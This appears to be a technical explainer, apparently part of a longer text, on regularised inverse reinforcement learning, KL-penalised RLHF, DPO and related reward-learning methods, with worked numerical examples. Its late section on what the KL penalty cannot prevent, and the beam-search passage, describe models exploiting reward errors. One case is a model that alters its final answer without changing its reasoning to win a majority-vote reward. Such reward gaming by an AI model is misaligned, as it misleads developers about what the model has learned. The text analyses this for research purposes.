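Geist and colleagues show how to construct a reward for a known policy, but consider their result not very practical. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that needs only the penalty and its gradient. For a demonstrator with policy $\pi_E$, one solution is

$$t(s,a) = \nabla\Omega(\pi_E)(a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_E(a' \mid s)\, \nabla\Omega(\pi_E)(a') + \Omega(\pi_E),$$

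where every term uses the action probabilities in state $s$. Under this reward, the expected reward minus the penalty for any other policy $\pi$ is

$$-D_\Omega(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E), \qquad D_\Omega(p \,\|\, q) = \Omega(p) - \Omega(q) - \sum_a \nabla\Omega(q)(a)\,\big(p(a) - q(a)\big).$$

$D_\Omega$ is a Bregman divergence, which is never negative and is zero when the policies agree. Copying the demonstrator is therefore the best response to the reward. For Shannon entropy, the divergence is the KL divergence and the reward is $\log \pi_E$, as before. For Tsallis entropy with index 2, the divergence is half the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities.

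Potential shaping still leaves the policy unchanged. If every action has a positive probability and $\Omega$ is differentiable, shaping is also the only ambiguity, because the policy determines each state's action values up to a constant. Actions with zero probability add more ambiguity. For the policy 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the formula gives rewards of −0.06, −0.56 and −0.81. Adding 1.06 to each gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two match the original rewards, but the third is at the threshold instead of the original −1. Any lower value for the third reward would give the same policy.

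When the demonstrator's policy is unknown, the researchers use an algorithm called RAIRL. It trains a classifier of the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(s,a) - t(s,a;\pi))}}$$

to tell demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour, where $t(s,a;\pi)$ is the formula applied to that policy. The best $r$ equals $t(s,a;\pi)$ plus the log ratio of the demonstrator's visits to the policy's. The algorithm then improves the policy under $r$ and repeats. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the log ratio is zero and $r$ is the formula's reward.

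In a choice between four actions, RAIRL recovered this reward when the demonstrator used all four, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4. When the demonstrator used only two, an unrestricted neural network got the rewards of the unused actions wrong for lack of samples, but a network built to represent a probability distribution recovered them. In a navigation task with eight directions and 1,000 demonstrations, new policies trained on the second network's rewards matched the demonstrator more closely than those trained on the unrestricted network's rewards, but no more closely than policies that copied the demonstrator directly.

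Jeon and colleagues also trained simulated robots on 100 demonstrations each, using Tsallis entropy with indices of 1, 1.5 and 2. With all three indices, the robots reached the demonstrator's score on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, but with none did they reach it on Ant within two million steps. Index 2 usually brought the policy closest to the demonstrator's, even when closeness was measured by KL divergence. But when the researchers trained new policies on the final learned rewards, the new policies did not properly approach the demonstrator's.

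They suspect this is because the formula uses probability densities, which have no upper limit. For eight independent controls, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average density is about a million. As with guided cost learning, the policy was more useful than the reward.

### Choosing the penalty

Geist and colleagues left open which penalty suits which problem. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a way to think about the choice. It proves that a policy's penalised value equals its worst-case value when an adversary can add an error $e(a)$ to each action's reward, subject to $\Omega^*(-e) \le 0$.

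For Shannon entropy, this condition is $\sum_a e^{-e(a)} \le 1$, and the adversary adds $-\log \pi(a)$, the same amount that Gumbel noise adds on average to an action when it is chosen. This amount grows without limit as an action becomes rare, so an agent that guards against these errors gives every action some probability. For Tsallis entropy with index 2, the adversary never adds more than 1. For the commuter who takes the motorway 70% of the time, it adds 0.09 to the motorway and 0.49 to the streets. Because the additions are bounded, an agent can safely give zero probability to an action that looks bad enough.

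A penalty can also represent a person's private reasons, modelled as random noise in the reward. *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (2020) shows a nested relationship between regularised MDPs and MDPs with this kind of noise. Gumbel noise gives the softmax. With two roads, sparsemax follows if the difference between their noise terms is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, so the person always takes the better road when its value is higher by at least 1.

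Demonstrations from a single environment can't settle which penalty is right if the reward is unrestricted, because Jeon and colleagues' formula finds a reward for any of them. Known changes to the reward can help. Suppose again that a £2 toll reduces the commuter's use of the motorway from 70% to 50%. The two models then predict the following for higher tolls:

| Toll | £0 | £2 | £4 | £6 | £8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
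| Softmax | 70% | 50% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| Sparsemax | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

The predictions agree for tolls up to £4, so only a toll high enough to make motorway trips rare can distinguish the models. At £8, a single motorway trip would rule out this sparsemax model. Under the softmax model, the probability of 60 mornings without a motorway trip is only about 1%.

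## How does the same policy arise in language model training?

The KL divergence from a reference policy also fits the theory of regularised MDPs and is a common penalty in language model training. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It first learns from a large body of text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers from those comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned model it started from.

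### Tilting a reference model

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the training problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ plays the role of the temperature. To solve it, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

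Substituting $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
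|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |
| "Yes, probably" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | under 0.001 |
| "Yes, definitely" | 0.2 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.53 | over 0.999 |

With $\beta = 1$, the expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.32. If the reference is uniform, the KL penalty is the same as a Shannon entropy bonus, apart from a constant. The solution is then the ordinary softmax, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

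*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to Kappen and Todorov's work on linearly solvable control, where the passive dynamics are the reference. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) points out that, because of the penalty, answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference. The same paper considers training in rounds, where each round's result becomes the next round's reference. After $m$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{m r/\beta}$, the same as after one round with a penalty of $\beta/m$. Three rounds at $\beta = 1$ would give "Yes, definitely" a probability of about 93%.

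### Tokens as actions

Text generation is an MDP whose states are the prompt plus the tokens so far and whose actions are the next tokens. The transition just appends the chosen token, so it involves no chance. The trajectory form of 2008 and the causal form of 2010 therefore agree, and we can find the optimal distribution over whole answers one token at a time:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

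$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The log ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability, times $\beta$, is therefore a soft advantage. It measures how much better a token is than the soft value of the state in which the model chooses it. For the three answers, with $\beta = 1$:

| Token | Reference | Optimum | Log ratio |
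|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.496 |
| "probably", after "Yes" | 0.6 | 0.356 | −0.523 |
| "definitely", after "Yes" | 0.4 | 0.644 | 0.477 |

The reward model scores only finished answers, but "Yes" still has a positive log ratio because it leads to better answers. The two log ratios in "Yes, definitely" add up to 0.973, which is its reward of 2 minus the soft value of 1.027 at the start.

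### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts by solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

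$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to list. But RLHF normally assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person makes a Boltzmann choice between two answers to the same prompt:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Only the difference in reward matters, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other, and $k_\theta(y)$ for an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. DPO then minimises

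$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{k_\theta(y_w)}{k_\theta(y_l)}\Big).$$

Suppose people prefer "Yes, definitely" to "Yes, probably" 73.1% of the time and to "No" 88.1% of the time. The reward for "Yes, definitely" must then be higher than the other two rewards by 1 and 2, respectively. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum in the table is the only set of probabilities that sums to 1 and has log ratios with these differences.

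Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The update is larger when the model's implicit reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

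DPO and maximum entropy IRL both treat a policy as the soft-optimal response to an unknown reward, and fit that reward by maximum likelihood. IRL learns from demonstrations, and the likelihood of a demonstration depends on everything else the demonstrator could have done, so IRL needs the partition function or the soft values. DPO needs neither because it learns from comparisons between two answers, but a comparison provides no information about other answers. For example, if people compare only the two "Yes" answers, the loss stays the same when both become half as probable and "No" gains the probability they lost.

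The temperature in IRL also describes how consistently the demonstrator chooses, but in DPO an engineer picks $\beta$. The consistency of the people comparing answers then determines the scale of the reward. If they all prefer the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios grows, whatever $\beta$ is. The best fit gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, much as it gave left turns a weight of minus infinity for the driver who never turned left.

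### Reading DPO token by token

DPO's original derivation treats the whole answer as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same loss in the token-level MDP. The soft values cancel along each answer except for the one at the start, which is the same for both answers. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model's logits, the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities, are soft Q values for some reward. (Their Q includes $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which the version above keeps separate.) DPO can represent any token-level reward up to potential shaping, which leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

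On this reading, a model trained only on comparisons of whole answers might learn which tokens were at fault. In one example, the researchers put the wrong salary and position level into a summary of a job offer. The log ratios identified the wrong tokens and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers present this as qualitative evidence, since it comes from a few examples.

A second test used beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones. For a soft-optimal model, searching for a probable answer is the same as searching for one with a high reward after the KL penalty. On 256 prompts for summarising Reddit posts, using five beams raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation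 of an imperfect reward.

The theory also accounts for a surprising effect of DPO, which is that the preferred answers in the training data often become less probable. The average log ratio over the reference model's own answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

which is negative whenever training changes anything. For the three answers it is −0.327, and even "Yes, probably" becomes slightly less likely despite its positive reward. Engineers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first. Those answers are then typical of the reference, so their log probability has to fall on average.

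### Rewards inside a model's logits

If logits are soft Q values, supervised fine-tuning may already be a form of IRL. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, without discounting, fine-tuning on example answers is the same as IQ-Learn with no penalty on the reward. In *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues claim to find a general-purpose reward model inside language models trained only to predict the next token. They call its reward "endogenous". According to a review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), their proof assumes that the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations.

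The mathematics is sound, but it gives less than it seems to. Taking the temperature as 1 and leaving out the reference, the extracted reward for a token is $Q(s,a) - V(s')$. Adding these up along an answer gives

$$\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) = V(s_0) + \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

So for complete answers to the same prompt, ranking by endogenous reward is just ranking by the model's own log probability.

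The rewards of single tokens are partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit after "Yes" does not change any probabilities, but it subtracts 5 from the reward for "Yes" and adds 5 to the reward for whichever token follows. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) therefore equates logits with Q values only up to a term that depends on the state. *LC-ERD* (2026) equates the two exactly and recovers a reward directly, without accounting for this arbitrariness.

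Using log probability as a reward can also make a model's answers more predictable. Suppose a model chooses "probably" 60% of the time and "definitely" 40%. If the same model provides both the reference and the reward, training with $\beta = 1$ squares the probabilities and renormalises them, so "probably" rises to 69%. Without the KL penalty, it would rise to 100%. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this kind of problem a triviality bias and corrects it by comparing a specialist model with a generalist one. *Beyond Imitation* also measures its reward relative to a baseline.

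*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that predict whether an answer will be correct. It uses the soft-optimal relation between policy and value as motivation, not as proof. That caution is sensible, because the soft value of whatever reward explains a model's text may not track correctness.

### IRL from example answers

A penalty on the reward can settle what likelihood leaves open. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn as ordinary fine-tuning plus one extra term:

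$$\min_{\pi, v}\; \mathbb{E}_E\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The bracketed expression is the reward that the policy and the values imply, so the extra term discourages large implied rewards. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is plain likelihood training. The method needs only the example answers, so it avoids the slow step of generating text during training.

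The researchers tested IQ-Learn on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on a version of PaLM 2, with tasks in summarisation, translation and school mathematics. It did slightly better at the tasks than likelihood training and produced more varied answers. An update took 196 milliseconds with IQ-Learn and 189 with likelihood training on the smallest T5 model, and 1,355 and 1,031 on the largest. Generating text during training would have added 443 milliseconds on the smallest model and 1,823 on the largest. On school mathematics with the smallest model, generating text during training made answers more varied but hardly more accurate. GAIL, the adversarial alternative, was hard to stabilise.

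They also checked whether the learned reward for the model's answers rose with the answers' quality, using a version of IQ-Learn that does include some generated text in training. The table gives the rank correlation between total reward and quality.

| Task and measure of quality | IQ-Learn | Likelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, word overlap with the example | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English–German translation, BLEU score | 0.43 | −0.05 |
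| School mathematics, correct with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The last column suggests that it is hard to recover a useful reward from an ordinary fine-tuned model. Part of the failure may come from the arbitrary value $V(s_0)$, which differs from prompt to prompt and could hide a real relationship within each prompt. The IQ-Learn column is encouraging, but word overlap and BLEU only measure how close the output is to an example text. The reward was least informative for mathematics, where only the final answer counts.

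Other methods learn an explicit reward network together with the policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states the problem as

$$\max_\phi \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_E\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y')\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the dual problem of MCE IRL with a reference model in place of the uniform policy. The reward is trained to separate the example answers from the model's own, and the model is trained to reduce the difference between them. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) applies a similar adversarial approach to reasoning problems and examines whether the learned reward can recover the structure of an exact reward. It also describes RARO, a 2025 method by Cai and colleagues in which a single model both writes answers and tells them apart from the examples.

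*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) moves back toward the original feature-based method. Its reward depends on a small set of features of the whole response, and a lightweight classifier learns it by separating example answers from the model's own. The paper reports improvements when the reward picks the best of several answers and when it guides reinforcement learning, with or without prior supervised fine-tuning. A reward built on a few named features is easier to inspect than a large network, but as with the commuter's road types, it can't represent anything the features leave out.

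### Does an explicit reward add anything?

DPO and RLHF learn from the same comparisons, and a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods have the same solution if the optimisation is exact and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards that the policy can represent implicitly. They give a similar result for fine-tuning on demonstrations, where one way of training against the model's own samples has the same expected gradient as maximum likelihood training.

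The two-stage method usually performs better in practice, and Swamy and colleagues tried to find out why. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with both methods, using the same comparisons, starting model and DPO loss for each. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the policy then trained on the best and the worst. Its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than that of direct training, and the gap stayed about the same with less data.

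Several explanations for the gap fitted the results poorly. Both versions had the same kind of regularisation, and matching the number of training steps didn't remove the gap. Adding machine-labelled summaries for nearly three times as many prompts barely helped.

Their preferred explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If so, training can first find a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO learns something closer to a Q function, which has to account for everything that might follow each token. A softmax is enough to turn Q values into a policy, but computing Q values from a reward requires solving a planning problem. This is the old argument for IRL over copying behaviour, that the reward is often simpler to learn.

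Some of their evidence supports this directly. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries. When the task was to write two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, the two-stage method's advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point.

It disappeared when the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, since recognising a good answer then requires knowing the reference. That result is less decisive, because a reward model that can't see the reference may be too inaccurate to help. All the experiments tested summarisation with fairly small models, so they don't show how much the explanation matters for long reasoning or for agents. The researchers claim only that this explanation has the least evidence against it.

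They also doubt the usual reason for preferring IRL to copying, that a learner needs to practise recovering from its own mistakes. A language model can't delete a token it has written, so it may have little recovery to practise unless it is given some way to backtrack.

### Where the KL penalty survives

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as typical of RLHF. In practice, the learner estimates the penalty at each token from the difference in log probability and adds the reward model's score at the end. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, uses the penalty to keep its language and format from deteriorating. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) uses it in safety training but measures the divergence from an "old" policy. If each round replaces that policy with a newer one, the drift can build up, as in the three-round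 example.

The KL penalty is less clearly needed when a program can check the answer. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty is mainly there to keep the model where a learned reward is reliable. With checkable answers and a fixed penalty on length, there is no learned reward, so this reason doesn't apply, and dropping the KL term saves the memory used by the reference model. These sources are weak evidence about how companies train their largest models.

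Dropping the penalty causes problems even with a perfect checker. If both "Yes" answers are correct, the KL optimum keeps them in a 3 to 2 ratio for any positive $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, every split between them is optimal, so the result depends on incidental details of training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* also warns of catastrophic forgetting, since the objective no longer includes the original model.

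### What the penalty cannot prevent

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the KL term as keeping the policy where the reward model learned its scores and where the language is known to be reasonable. But the penalty is finite, and the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward. Suppose a nonsense answer has a reference probability of one in a million. If the reward model wrongly scores it 10, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ produces it 0.8% of the time. With a score of 20, the rate is 99.4%.

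A model can also exploit the errors while incurring only a small penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model can change its final answer without changing its reasoning, so it incurs the penalty on just a few tokens. If the majority answer has a probability of 40% after some line of reasoning, making it certain adds 0.92 nats of KL divergence, however long the reasoning is. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.09 and the expected reward rises by 0.6.

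A single reward may not fit the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues note that combining different people's preferences can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No Bradley–Terry reward can represent a cycle, so when the comparisons contain one, both DPO and a standard reward model fit a preference that nobody holds.

The equations also assume that the current text and the token the model chooses fully determine the next state. This assumption fails when a model talks to a user or browses the web, because the next state then includes a reply that the model didn't choose. Rafailov and colleagues suggest using DPO for conversations and web agents, but the soft values no longer cancel in those settings.

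DPO can go wrong when an assistant has to make the commuter's choice from the bridge example, between a sure return of 1 on the motorway and an even chance of 3 or −3 on the bridge route. People compare finished trips, so they prefer the bridge route 88% of the time if the bridge was open and 1.8% if it was closed. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, DPO fits the average of these two rates, so the assistant takes the bridge route 45% of the time, the same rate as under the 2008 formula before its approximation. Under the causal model, it would take the bridge route 27% of the time.
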